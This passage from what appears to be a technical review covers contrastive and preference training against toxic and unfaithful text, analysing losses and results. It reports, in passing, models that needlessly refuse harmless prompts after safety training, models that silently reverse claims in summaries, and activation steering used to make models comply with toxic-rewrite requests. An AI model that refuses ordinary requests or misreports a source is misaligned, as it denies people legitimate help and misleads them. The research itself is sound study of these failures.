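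Lu and colleagues trained models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and up to 1,000 harmful responses that the model had written after instruction training. They compared the new term with a form of unlikelihood loss on the same data. With 1,000 harmful responses, Llama 7B gave almost no harmful replies to 518 toxic prompts after training with either loss. With only 100, it gave 55 harmful replies after unlikelihood training and 5 after training with the new term. For Llama 13B, the figures were 74 and 6. This is good evidence that taking meaning into account makes better use of scarce negatives. Answers to ordinary instructions were no worse than after standard fine-tuning.

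As the models became safer, however, they began to refuse harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The training data contained no refusals. When Lu and colleagues trained models on safe answers to the toxic prompts instead, the trade-off between safety and needless refusals was almost the same, so examples of refusal do not seem to be the cause.

Lu and colleagues tried to correct this by adding 3,335 harmless questions that contained words from the toxic prompts, with answers from another language model. Llama 7B was less safe with this data than without it. When they raised the weight of the repelling term to compensate, the model started to give answers that were not in English. They suspect the machine-written data was the cause, but a repelling term that depends only on distance from harmful words also does nothing to keep the model in the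 same language.

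## Negatives written by a language model: contrastive perplexity

LOT replaces negative texts with a model trained on toxic text. Contrastive perplexity uses negative texts again, but another language model writes them. In *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation*, Klein and Nabi (2024) had an uncensored version of the chatbot Vicuna-13B rewrite neutral sentences both plainly and toxically. They then trained other models so that the toxic versions were harder to predict than the plain ones. A 2025 revision of the paper has slightly different results.

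Klein and Nabi want models to discuss sensitive subjects politely instead of refusing to. They point out that a toxic and a harmless way of expressing an idea often differ by only a few words. In one of their examples, "She acts like a moron" becomes "I don't like her behaviour".

### Plain and toxic versions of one sentence

The neutral sentences come from SafeNLP, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about 13 groups, including Muslims, women and people with physical disabilities. Training has four steps:

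1. Vicuna writes several plain paraphrases and several toxic paraphrases of a neutral sentence.
2. The model in training reads each version and computes its perplexity.
3. The algorithm averages the perplexities of the plain versions. This average is the prototype.
4. The model takes a training step on a loss that is low when the plain versions are close to the prototype and the toxic versions are far from it.

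In the 2024 version, Klein and Nabi report good results with five plain and five toxic versions, or with two or three plain and seven or eight toxic. They made one pass through the data and trained only a small set of added weights.

The generator has to be uncensored because safety training makes a model less likely to write toxic text. *ToxiGAN* (2026), which creates toxic text for training classifiers, reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 tended to avoid or failed at writing explicitly toxic text, even with prompts designed to elicit it.

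Toxic paraphrases are hard negatives because they keep the content of the neutral sentence and change its tone. When both versions mention a minority group, a model can't separate them by avoiding the subject. This should reduce the risk, also present in Click, of teaching the model to avoid mentioning minority groups.

### The loss

For a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plain versions and a set $\mathcal{N}$ of toxic ones, the prototype is

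$$c = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{P}} \mathrm{PPL}(x)$$

Each version gets a value for how close its perplexity is to the prototype:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\exp\bigl(-|\mathrm{PPL}(x) - c|\bigr)$$

The loss depends on the plain versions' share of the total closeness:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CP}} = -\log\frac{\sum_{x \in \mathcal{P}} d(x)}{\sum_{x \in \mathcal{P}} d(x) + \sum_{x \in \mathcal{N}} d(x)}$$

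Suppose three plain versions have perplexities of 8, 10 and 12, and two toxic versions have 11 and 15. The prototype is 10. With $\tau = 1$, the plain versions have closeness values of 0.135, 1 and 0.135, and the toxic ones have 0.368 and 0.007. The plain share is 1.271 out of 1.645, or 0.772, so the loss is $-\ln 0.772$, or 0.258.

If the prototype stays fixed, the push on a toxic version is proportional to its closeness. The version at 11 therefore gets a push about 55 times as strong as the version at 15. Much as with the margin in Click, the loss has almost no effect on toxic text that is already far away. Perplexity averages over tokens, so a long paraphrase doesn't look improbable just because of its length.

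The loss uses differences in perplexity, however, and the same difference can correspond to very different changes in probability. Raising a sentence's perplexity from 10 to 15 lowers its typical token probability by a third. Raising it from 100 to 105 lowers that probability by only 5%, but the loss treats the two changes alike. Adding the same amount to every perplexity doesn't change the loss, so it doesn't stop the model from becoming worse at predicting plain and toxic text together.

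### Two features of the printed formula

The temperature $\tau$ has no effect in the formula printed in 2025, because it divides every closeness value by the same number and so cancels out of the ratio. In the 2024 version it is inside the exponent, so it does change the loss. With $\tau = 0.1$, one of the values Klein and Nabi used, the loss in the example would be about 0.00005 instead of 0.258, and the model would have almost nothing to learn from these five sentences. Klein and Nabi searched over several temperatures, which suggests that their program used the 2024 version. In October 2025 the public code probably could not have confirmed this, since a licence check by REUSE (2025) found a single file in the project's repository.

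The second feature, the use of absolute distance, has more serious consequences. The loss falls as a toxic version's perplexity moves away from the prototype in either direction. If a toxic version has a perplexity of 9 and the prototype stays at 10, training lowers the perplexity further, which makes the toxic sentence more probable. If the prototype can move, and this is the only toxic version, the step also makes all three plain versions less probable.

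This may not be rare. In the 2025 abstract, Klein and Nabi describe the toxic versions as similar to the plain ones in probability as well as meaning. If so, many of them should start below the prototype. The prototype is also sensitive to outliers because it is an average. If the plain version at 12 were a clumsy paraphrase with a perplexity of 60, the prototype would be 26. Both toxic versions would then be below it, and closer to it than any plain version. Toxicity did fall in the experiments, so the loss must usually have raised the perplexity of toxic versions, but a loss that penalised only toxic versions with low perplexity would avoid the problem.

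SimPO, a method for training on pairs of better and worse answers, avoids it. It scores a text by its average log-probability per token, which is minus the logarithm of its perplexity, and trains the model to give the better text the higher score. If the plain version had a perplexity of 10 and the toxic one 9, SimPO would raise the toxic version's perplexity relative to the plain one's. Contrastive perplexity and SimPO are both simpler to run than DPO and PPO, two older methods for learning from preferences. DPO needs a frozen copy of the original model, and PPO usually needs a reward model and has to generate new answers throughout training.

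### Toxicity and similarity to the prompt

For the main test, Klein and Nabi had each model continue hateful statements from SafeNLP. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, classified each continuation as toxic or non-toxic. Another encoder measured the embedding similarity between each continuation and its prompt.

They also tested using the trained model to rewrite another model's output, which requires no access to the other model's weights. In the 2024 version, a Mistral-7B-Instruct model with contrastive training rewrote the continuations of several models without that training. The last column of the table gives the results for three of them.

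| Model | Toxic continuations, before and after training | Similarity to prompt, before and after training | Output rewritten by another model (2024): toxicity, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33.1% → 4.3% | 0.48 → 0.40 | 7.8%, 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B | 76.9% → 11.4% | 0.84 → 0.24 | 20.4%, 0.66 |
| Falcon-7B | 58.9% → 36.6% | 0.66 → 0.46 | 15.1%, 0.54 |

Mistral-7B had the best result, with toxicity falling to about an eighth of its original level and only a moderate loss of similarity. The reduction was between 80% and 92% for each of the 13 groups. Toxicity fell from 52.9% to 7.1% on prompts about women, which had the highest rate before training, and from 20.2% to 2.4% on prompts about people from the Middle East, which had the lowest. Falcon-7B improved much less, and more than a third of its continuations were still toxic.

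The Llama-2 figures are harder to interpret. Klein and Nabi associate its original similarity of 0.84 with a tendency to repeat the prompt. Repeating a hateful statement counts as toxic, so part of the fall from 76.9% to 11.4% probably occurs because the model no longer repeats prompts. But its new similarity is 0.24, and Klein and Nabi link values below 0.3 to degenerate text. Many of the harmless continuations may therefore have little to do with the prompt.

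Low similarity doesn't prove that a reply is irrelevant, since a sensible objection to a hateful statement can score as low as an unrelated sentence. Klein and Nabi found that GPT-3.5 also scored low on both toxicity and similarity, which they attribute to extensive safety testing. Human ratings of relevance would be a better check, particularly for Llama-2.

Some of the printed examples show that a toxicity score can be a poor measure of quality. In one prompt, the speaker suspects that a Mexican colleague deals drugs and will steal from work. The original Mistral-7B replied that it was not sure what the speaker meant by stealing. After training, it replied that it was not sure whether the colleague was a drug dealer or was going to steal. Klein and Nabi say that the trained model tends to question the assumptions in a prompt, but here the original model arguably did that better.

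The test conditions also favoured the method in two ways. The prompts came from the same collection as the neutral training sentences and concerned the same groups, so the results are weak evidence about other kinds of toxic text. The models sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which nearly always selects the most probable tokens. Such a test could miss toxic replies that remain among the less probable ones, as unhelpful replies did in *Muffin*.

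### Rewriting another model's output

Rewriting gave a better balance than direct training for two of the three models. Falcon-7B's rewritten output had less than half the toxicity of its output after direct training, and slightly higher similarity. For Llama-2, rewriting left more toxicity (20.4% compared with 11.4%) but kept far more of the content. For Mistral-7B, direct training produced clearly less toxic output at about the same similarity. The disadvantage of rewriting is that a second model has to process every reply.

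An ordinary chatbot may also tone down a text when it paraphrases it, so it is hard to tell how much of this benefit comes from contrastive training. The 2024 version describes a baseline in which Mistral-7B-Instruct rewrote Mistral-7B's output without contrastive training. The baseline's toxicity (32.7%) and similarity (0.484) are identical to those reported for the same output without rewriting. Either the rewriting changed neither average or the table contains an error.

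The rewritten replies also tend to be long. In the example about the colleague, the rewriter turned a one-sentence reply into a paragraph of advice about evidence, professionalism and contacting the personnel department. The result is harmless and relevant, but it reads more like a new answer than a paraphrase.

### Training with only one kind of paraphrase

Removing either set of paraphrases made the method fail. With toxic versions alone, toxicity fell to 0%, but the model wrote meaningless strings of characters whose similarity to the prompt was 0.08. With plain versions alone, toxicity rose to 65.1%.

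The first failure is to be expected when a loss has a repelling term but no attracting term. The second is more surprising, since the training text was harmless. Training on paraphrases may encourage a model to restate its input, and the test inputs were hateful. Both runs must also have used a modified loss. Without toxic versions, the ratio in the printed formula is always 1, so there is nothing to learn, and without plain versions there is no prototype.

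LOT still worked with only one of its two divergence terms, but it kept the ordinary language-modelling loss. The contrastive perplexity loss, as printed, has no language-modelling term, so training relies on the plain paraphrases alone to keep the model's language intact.

### Effects on fluency and general ability

With both sets in use, the method did little damage to the model's general ability. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose only from 7.20 to 7.27. The loss alone would have allowed a larger rise, because it lets plain and toxic text become less predictable together. The short training and the small number of trained weights may have helped to prevent this.

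In the 2024 version, Mistral-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.71 to 0.68. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.02 on the other nine benchmarks, which included tests of common sense, reading comprehension and mathematics.

In the 2024 version, contrastive training also reduced the toxicity of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, from 22.2% to 1.9%. Its TriviaQA accuracy afterwards was only 0.51, but the table has no score for the model before contrastive training, so the low accuracy may come from the earlier instruction training.

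These benchmarks measure how well a model predicts human text or answers questions, but not how well it writes after a hateful prompt. Llama-2's low similarity suggests the damage would be in that writing.

### What the generator leaves out

A model can learn to avoid only the kinds of toxicity in its training examples. Klein and Nabi acknowledge that toxic statements missing from Vicuna's training data or from its paraphrases will probably remain. They also warn that groups that rarely appear in the data may benefit less.

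Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) provide more direct evidence in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, a paper on detoxifying sentences. They altered the internal activations of five language models so that the models would comply with requests to make neutral sentences toxic. They then trained BART to turn the toxic versions back into neutral ones and tested it on toxic sentences written by people. The overall score combined non-toxicity, similarity in meaning and fluency.

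| Toxic half of the training pairs | Overall score | Distinct insults in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.481 | 390 |
| Models rewrote neutral sentences from the same dataset | 0.428–0.459 | 293–367 |
| Models rewrote negative film reviews | 0.322–0.362 | 326–386 |

Pletenev and colleagues blame the narrow vocabulary of the machine-written text. Qwen3-32B used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most common swear word in the human data occurred 6,080 times.

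Their figures support this only in part, because the number of distinct insults does not predict the results well. The dataset with the fewest, 293, produced a better detoxifier than one with 342. One set of rewritten reviews had 386, almost as many as the human data, but its detoxifier scored only 0.338. The heavy repetition of a few words may matter more than the total number of insults. Similarity in meaning fell most in the review experiments, and Pletenev and colleagues think that adding insults to text that was already negative often distorted its meaning. Starting from neutral sentences, as Klein and Nabi did, reduces this problem.

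Repetition could be worse for contrastive perplexity than for a detoxifier. If most toxic versions contain the same swear word, the model can raise their perplexity just by making that word improbable. Training would then do little to change its predictions for contempt expressed in ordinary language, which toxicity classifiers also tend to miss.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, also used Vicuna-13B to write paired toxic and harmless paraphrases, and drew partly on a dataset of implicit hate speech. They measured how the two versions differed in the activity of selected attention heads, components of the network that pass information between tokens, rather than training on the pairs' perplexity. They then shifted those heads toward the harmless side during generation to reduce toxicity. Because toxic language takes many forms, one variant calculates the shift from the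 pairs most similar to the current input rather than from the average of all pairs. The method reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than its competitors. The variant makes better use of diverse examples, but it still depends on the model that writes the pairs to provide them.

### Learning the source instead of the attribute

Machine-written text differs recognisably from human text. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), model-written responses were about three times as long as human ones and had a less varied vocabulary, with a diversity score of 79.60 compared with 89.15. The human text was also harder for language models to predict. So if all the negatives are machine-written and all the positives are human-written, a model can tell them apart without learning anything about toxicity.

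In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much damage this can do in document search. They trained a model to place search queries close to relevant documents and far from irrelevant ones, and compared two kinds of hard negative. Mined negatives were real documents that shared many words with the query but didn't answer it, while generated negatives were written by a language model. The scores below measure the ranking of the top ten results out of 100, averaged over four datasets.

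| Negatives used in training | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Mined only | 64.65 |
| Generated only | 1.71 |
| Mined and generated | 63.05 |
| Mined and improved generated, with an extra loss term | 66.55 |

Training the search model with only generated negatives made it almost useless. Mixing just three generated negatives with 15 mined ones still made the results worse on three of the four datasets.

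Zhang and colleagues found two causes. Many generated documents were too vague or had drifted off the topic, and about 24% fell into clusters made up only of generated documents. The search model also learned to recognise generated text. Partway through training, these negatives had almost no weight in the loss because the model separated them so easily. They still changed its parameters considerably, but these changes had less and less to do with relevance.

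Zhang and colleagues addressed both causes. They had the generator list the requirements that made a document relevant and then violate only one, for example by replacing the enzyme in question with a related one. The generator also imitated the style of real documents. An extra loss term spread out the generated documents' similarity scores, which made it harder to tell a document's source from its score. On one dataset, the better negatives alone improved the ranking score by 0.9 points, the extra loss term alone by 0.4, and both together by 2.3.

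This evidence comes from a different task, and in that search study only the negatives were machine-written. Contrastive perplexity has an important protection against the same failure because Vicuna writes both the plain and the toxic versions, so machine authorship does not reveal which is which.

The protection is incomplete because the two requests to Vicuna differ. The toxic request may produce text with more exclamations, a more informal style or the same few swear words. A model trained on perplexity could then learn to avoid that style even in harmless text, much as unlikelihood training on toxic Reddit posts made harmless Reddit posts harder for a model to predict. A useful test would measure the trained model's perplexity on toxic sentences written by people and by other generators, and on harmless sentences in an equally informal style.

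A similar problem can occur in safety training for chatbots. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer and the model being trained wrote the rejected one, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but attacks designed to obtain harmful answers still succeeded 54% of the time on average. When the model wrote both answers and a reward model chose between them, only 14% of attacks succeeded.

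The experiment changed more than the source of the answers, since there was no check that the rejected answers in the GPT-4o pairs were unsafe. When a reward model chose both answers from a pool of 11 models, the average success rate was 22%. The problem therefore seems to come more from letting one model supply all the good answers and another all the bad ones than from using several models. The relevant differences are also hard to remove. For pairs that combined answers from an existing dataset with the model's own, matching length or relevance or deleting formatting marks made almost no difference or made the results slightly worse.

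Klein and Nabi suggest using several generators to cover more kinds of toxicity. That should be safe as long as each generator writes both plain and toxic versions. If one wrote the plain sentences and another the toxic ones, the model could learn to recognise the generator rather than the toxicity.

*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) removes the outside generator. The negative is a toxic sentence that the model itself produced, the positive is a rewritten version of it, and DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrite. These negatives match what the model tends to write, which paraphrases from Vicuna may not. But the method finds only the toxic text that its prompts elicit, so rare kinds of toxicity may never enter the training data.

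## Avoiding toxic and unfaithful summaries with edited negatives

The toxic paraphrases in contrastive perplexity train a model to avoid toxic wording, but a summary must also be faithful to its source. Suppose a news article reports that a wildlife charity is caring for a starving owl from Flintshire, in Wales. If all the negatives are toxic, the loss doesn't train the model to prefer an accurate summary to one that places the owl in London or one that mentions only an animal in care, because none of the three is toxic.

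Unfaithful negatives, which contradict the source or add to it, train the model to avoid wrong summaries. They do less to prevent vague summaries, because a vague summary can be entirely true. In *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) trained models with both toxic and unfaithful negatives. They argue that existing methods for removing bias make models, especially small ones, less truthful or even unintelligible, and that contrastive training can avoid this trade-off.

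### Edited negatives in CLIFF

The unfaithful negatives come from an earlier paper, *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), which began by studying the mistakes that summarisation models make. In its sample, 58.7% of BART's summaries contained at least one extrinsic error, which is added content that neither the article nor Wikipedia supports. Intrinsic errors, which misuse content from the article, were less common, and over 55% of them involved names.

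Cao and Wang then created negatives with similar errors. The table paraphrases their results for the owl summary.

| Method | How it makes a negative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | A program replaces a name with another of the same type from the article | The starving owl came from Bettisfield |
| Masking and refilling | BART fills in a hidden name without seeing the article | The starving owl came from a field in South Yorkshire |
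| Regeneration | A summarisation model reads the article and rewrites everything from the name onwards | The starving owl came from Nottinghamshire and is now at a wildlife centre |
| Low-confidence generation | A program keeps a model's own summary if the model gave a name or number a low probability | An injured golden owl came from an old mine in Lancashire |

Low-confidence generation relies on the models' tendency to assign a low probability to the first token of a wrong name. In one summary, BART wrongly named Manchester City as the opponent in a football match and gave the first token of that name a probability of 0.10. It gave 0.92 to "Wayne", a player's first name that was correct but not in the article.

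Training with these negatives improved the automatic scores only slightly over ordinary fine-tuning on the same summaries. One of these scores, QuestEval, checks whether questions get the same answers from an article and its summary. It rose from 33.09 to 33.35 on XSum, a dataset with very short summaries, when the negatives were low-confidence summaries. On the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, it rose from 50.94 to 51.05.

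Human judges saw a larger difference. On XSum, they found the contrastive model's summary more faithful than the fine-tuned model's in 31.3% of comparisons and less faithful in 7.0%. However, they found it less informative more often (13.0%) than more informative (8.7%), so some of the gain in faithfulness may come from leaving information out. On CNN/Daily Mail, both faithfulness and informativeness improved.

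Carefully made negatives were not always necessary. On CNN/Daily Mail, judges were just as satisfied when Cao and Wang used the summaries of other articles as negatives. On XSum, where generated summaries contain more fabricated details, summaries that a model generated with low confidence worked better as negatives.

Cao and Wang also applied unlikelihood training to the same negatives. With BART, the contrastive loss scored higher than unlikelihood training on QuestEval in 12 of 14 comparisons. Unlikelihood training penalises every token in a negative, which is a particular problem with entity swaps because they leave nearly all of the summary correct.

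### Pushing representations apart

CLIFF's contrastive loss acts on the model's internal representations of the summaries. The algorithm averages the vectors from the model's last layer over all the tokens in a summary, and a small extra network turns the average into a vector $h$. For two positive summaries $i$ and $j$ of the same article, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ij} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(h_i, h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\cos(h_i, h_k)/\tau)}$$

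The sum runs over all the other summaries of the article, positive and negative. Cao and Wang set the temperature $\tau$ to 1 and gave this loss the same weight as the ordinary language-modelling loss.

Suppose a positive summary has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the other positive, 0.8 to a negative with a swapped name and 0.2 to an off-topic negative. The loss is 0.876. If training reduces the similarity to the name-swapped negative to 0, the loss falls to 0.644. With two negatives, the loss can't fall below 0.24 because a cosine is always between −1 and 1, so the repelling effect is bounded, as in LOT.

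Separating the vectors of two summaries does not necessarily make the negative one less probable. The last layer's vectors determine the logits, so moving them normally changes the model's predictions, but the loss does not specify which tokens should lose probability. The model could change its vectors in ways that hardly affect the logits, or the extra network could learn to tell the summaries apart while the model itself barely changes. In either case, the contrastive loss would fall, but the model could still write the same errors.

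Acting on representations may teach the model something more general than avoiding a particular word. "Bettisfield" is acceptable in another summary if that article supports it. But acting on representations can still damage the text. When Cao and Wang left out the extra network, the models produced more nonsense and repetition.

Other researchers have changed what the loss compares. Ishii and colleagues compared the vectors of an answer and the dialogue it was about, so they didn't need a second positive example. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Sachan and colleagues used a related loss to separate representations of harmful and benign text, aiming to make models more resistant to adversarial prompts.

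### Adding toxic negatives

Korkmaz and colleagues applied this approach to summaries of Reddit posts. They made positives by back-translation, translating a text into another language and back to change its wording but keep its meaning. For negatives, they prompted a language model to write toxic versions and also used low-confidence generation, entity swaps, and masking and refilling. A toxic version of the owl summary might insult the charity's staff but keep the owl in Flintshire, while an entity swap would change the owl's location without adding an insult.

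Their loss averages the vectors over named entities rather than all tokens, and has extra weight when toxic text is present. Averaging over names suits entity swaps, since the average then contains little besides the part that changed, but it suits toxic text less well. The models they tested, GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, process text from left to right, so the vector at a name depends only on the name and what comes before it. If a toxic version adds an insult after the final name in the text, the insult doesn't change the average, and the extra weight doesn't help because there is no difference to enlarge.

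For Llama-2-7B, the average toxicity score fell from 0.083 to 0.068, and the faithfulness score rose from 0.040 to 0.325. Korkmaz and colleagues compared this with counterfactual data augmentation, which trains a model on extra copies of texts with terms such as "he" and "she" swapped. That method reduced toxicity much further, to as low as 0.021, but slightly lowered faithfulness.

### Does the method avoid the trade-off?

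The negatives may have contributed little to the large rise in faithfulness, from 0.040 to 0.325. Korkmaz and colleagues did not include a model fine-tuned on the same summaries without the contrastive loss. In their sample outputs, comparison models sometimes copied the post or gave no summary. Training on example summaries should reduce these failures with or without negatives, so it could explain much of the increase.

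The faithfulness score is also uncertain. It comes from a type of classifier that Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs*, trained mainly on pairs of sentences labelled for whether one follows from the other. A copied post follows from itself and should score well, so an average of 0.040 is surprisingly low if copying was common. Achintalwar and colleagues found that their detectors were less accurate on long outputs because most of the training texts were short. If the faithfulness detector shares this weakness, part of the gain could come from writing shorter text.

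The comparison with counterfactual data augmentation does not show that contrastive training avoids the trade-off between toxicity and faithfulness either. Llama-2-7B's summaries were so unfaithful before training that they could hardly become less so, and their toxicity after contrastive training was still more than three times the lowest score achieved with augmentation. Contrastive training would have to remove as much toxicity as augmentation does while keeping the summaries faithful.

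GPT-2's results are less favourable. With a weight of 1 on the contrastive loss, its faithfulness was 0.086, compared with 0.118 for the untrained model. The standard deviations are also large, so the small fall in Llama-2-7B's toxicity is hard to rely on. The experiment shows that both scores can improve together in one model, but not that the negatives caused the improvement or that the trade-off has disappeared.

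### Evidence with a fine-tuned control

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) included the control missing here. They made negatives by replacing names in a good summary with false ones and rewriting some of its sentences to add unsupported information. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with DPO to prefer the good version. In the table, faithfulness is the share of a summary's statements that GPT-4o judged supported by the source. GPT-4o also rated relevance from 1 to 5.

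| Model size | Faithfulness, original model | Faithfulness, fine-tuned only | Faithfulness, DPO | Relevance, fine-tuned only | Relevance, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 3.15 | 3.19 |
| 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3.63 | 3.81 |
| 3B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4.22 | 4.09 |
| 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 4.38 | 4.39 |

The negatives improved faithfulness in the two smaller models and made no difference in the two larger ones, which made few mistakes to begin with. Fluency improved from 4.23 to 4.44 at 1.5 billion parameters and stayed about the same at the other three sizes. Lakara and colleagues also rated completeness, because very short summaries tend to score well on faithfulness. Completeness rose from 2.54 to 2.66 at 0.5 billion parameters, which suggests that this model did not become more faithful by leaving out more information. At 3 billion it fell slightly,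 from 3.52 to 3.43.

Fine-tuning alone added at most 0.03 to faithfulness, but these models could already write summaries. Fine-tuning might do far more for a model that often fails to produce one.

Fine-tuning can also make summaries less faithful. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on summaries by clinicians wrote more fluently but produced 57 hallucinations, nearly twice as many as before training. This may be because clinicians include things they know about a patient that are not in the notes, which would teach the model to add unsupported details. Training on preference pairs built with a detector of medical terms reduced the errors, particularly invented conditions and procedures. Since fine-tuning can make summaries either more or less faithful, the effect of negatives has to be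 measured against a fine-tuned model each time.

### How wrong a negative should be

Lakara and colleagues also varied the errors in the negatives for their smallest model. Fine-tuning without negatives gave a faithfulness score of 0.73. Negatives with only false names gave 0.71, so entity replacement on its own did not help. Adding unsupported information to a single sentence raised the score to 0.77, but adding it to between half and all of the text gave only 0.71.

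They argue that a heavily altered summary also differs in style, so the model learns to imitate the good summary's style instead of checking facts. This is the same problem as learning to recognise who wrote a text. The poor result for false names alone is harder to explain, though a difference of 0.02 may be chance. Negatives with false names cover only one type of error, and extrinsic errors were the more common type in Cao and Wang's study.

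*SCOPE* (2025) aims for a similar middle ground without editing a finished summary. It generates each negative by combining a model trained briefly on the task, which mostly follows the source, with a general language model, which writes fluently from what it learned in pretraining. The general model alone would produce text that is too easy to reject, and the task model alone would make too few errors. Text from the mixture should read well and mostly follow the source, with some unsupported passages.

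### When the source itself is offensive or false

Using toxic and unfaithful negatives together assumes that a good summary can be both harmless and accurate. The two aims conflict when the source contains a prejudiced or dangerous claim, because a faithful summary has to report it.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) used 940 pairs of documents to test how faithfully language models summarize. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the model would accept and the other made a conflicting claim. A summary could add a separate disclaimer and still count as faithful. All 22 model versions were less faithful to the conflicting documents, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The smallest gap was in a version trained without explicit safety data.

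The largest changes came during DPO. On sensitive topics, Tulu-3 70B faithfully summarised 90.9% of the conflicting documents before this stage and only 36.3% afterwards. In 46.9% of cases it reversed the claim without telling the reader, up from 6.2%. An ordinary toxicity score would not reveal these reversals, and might even improve because of them.

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that safety data often mark a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the worse answer, so training uses faithful text as a negative. Toxic negatives for Reddit summaries could have a similar effect, because the toxic summary of an abusive post may be more faithful than the polite one.

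To correct the problem, Zahraei and colleagues repeated the DPO stage for an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,119 new pairs. The positives were faithful summaries of conflicting documents, and the negatives were unfaithful ones. The gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 after the usual DPO training. They did not measure the effect on safety or general ability.

The model had a gap of only 6.3 points before any DPO, although that test used a slightly different prompt. The new pairs therefore seem to have avoided much of the harm from the usual training data, without making the model more faithful than it was at the start.

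## Preference optimisation and the danger of similar pairs

Several experiments on summaries used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a contrastive loss with one positive and one negative sample in each pair. DPO has made models less toxic in many languages, but it can lower the probability of the positive samples, particularly when the two samples in a pair are alike. This could be a problem for contrastive perplexity and edited summaries, which rely on negatives that closely resemble the positives.

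### The DPO loss

Before DPO, developers usually trained a reward model on human preferences, then used reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score well. A KL penalty kept the language model close to a frozen copy of itself, called the reference model.

DPO combines the two stages. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the best possible model under this penalty has a known form:

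$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The language model's probabilities can therefore replace a reward model.

In the usual model of human preferences, the probability that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The term that depends only on the prompt cancels, which leaves the DPO loss:

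$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method and reported that it matched or outperformed existing reinforcement-learning methods with almost no tuning.

The expression in square brackets is how much the positive's lead in log-probability has grown since training began. It starts at zero, so the loss starts at $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Each step pushes the two log-probabilities apart, less strongly as the lead grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push falls to about a quarter of its initial strength once the lead has grown by 20. A hinge loss such as Click's pushes at full strength until the lead reaches the margin, then stops.

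*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO and SLiC as one family because both losses depend on the model only through $\ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \ln \pi(y^- \mid x)$. Click's hinge has the same form as SLiC's, so the analysis also covers that part of Click's loss.

The reference model sets the starting point for each pair, but it does not stop both probabilities from falling. If the positive becomes 10 times less probable and the negative 1,000 times less probable, the positive's lead in log-probability grows by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, and the loss falls.

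### Toxic negatives made by steering

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) less toxic. They had the model continue each of a set of Wikipedia sentences in two ways. It generated the positive continuation without steering, choosing the most probable token at each step. For the negative continuation, they steered it with PPLM, a method that shifts the model's internal state in the direction that raises a simple classifier's toxicity score for that state. This produced 24,576 pairs, although training converged after about 6,000.

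The positives were already GPT-2's most likely output, so training on them alone should have changed little. Most of the effect probably came from the negatives.

The table gives the average Perspective score for replies to 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text. Lee and colleagues measured perplexity and F1 overlap on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
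| GPT-2 medium | 0.453 | 21.70 | 0.193 |
| With a toxicity vector subtracted during generation | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |
| After DPO, with seven neurons amplified | 0.458 | 23.30 | 0.195 |

DPO more than halved toxicity but slightly raised perplexity. It was only slightly better than subtracting one vector from the model's last layer, a method that needs no training pairs. Neither quality measure covers the replies to toxic prompts.

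Some toxic continuations also remained fairly probable. For the prompt "You are such a piece of", GPT-2's most probable next word was an expletive. After DPO, the most probable word was "work", but the expletive still ranked third, so a model that samples at random could still write it.

### What changes inside the model

At each position, a language model builds a hidden state, a vector that represents the text so far. Every layer contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its own fixed vector by an activation that depends on the text, then adds the result to the hidden state. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose vectors make insults or obscenities more likely.

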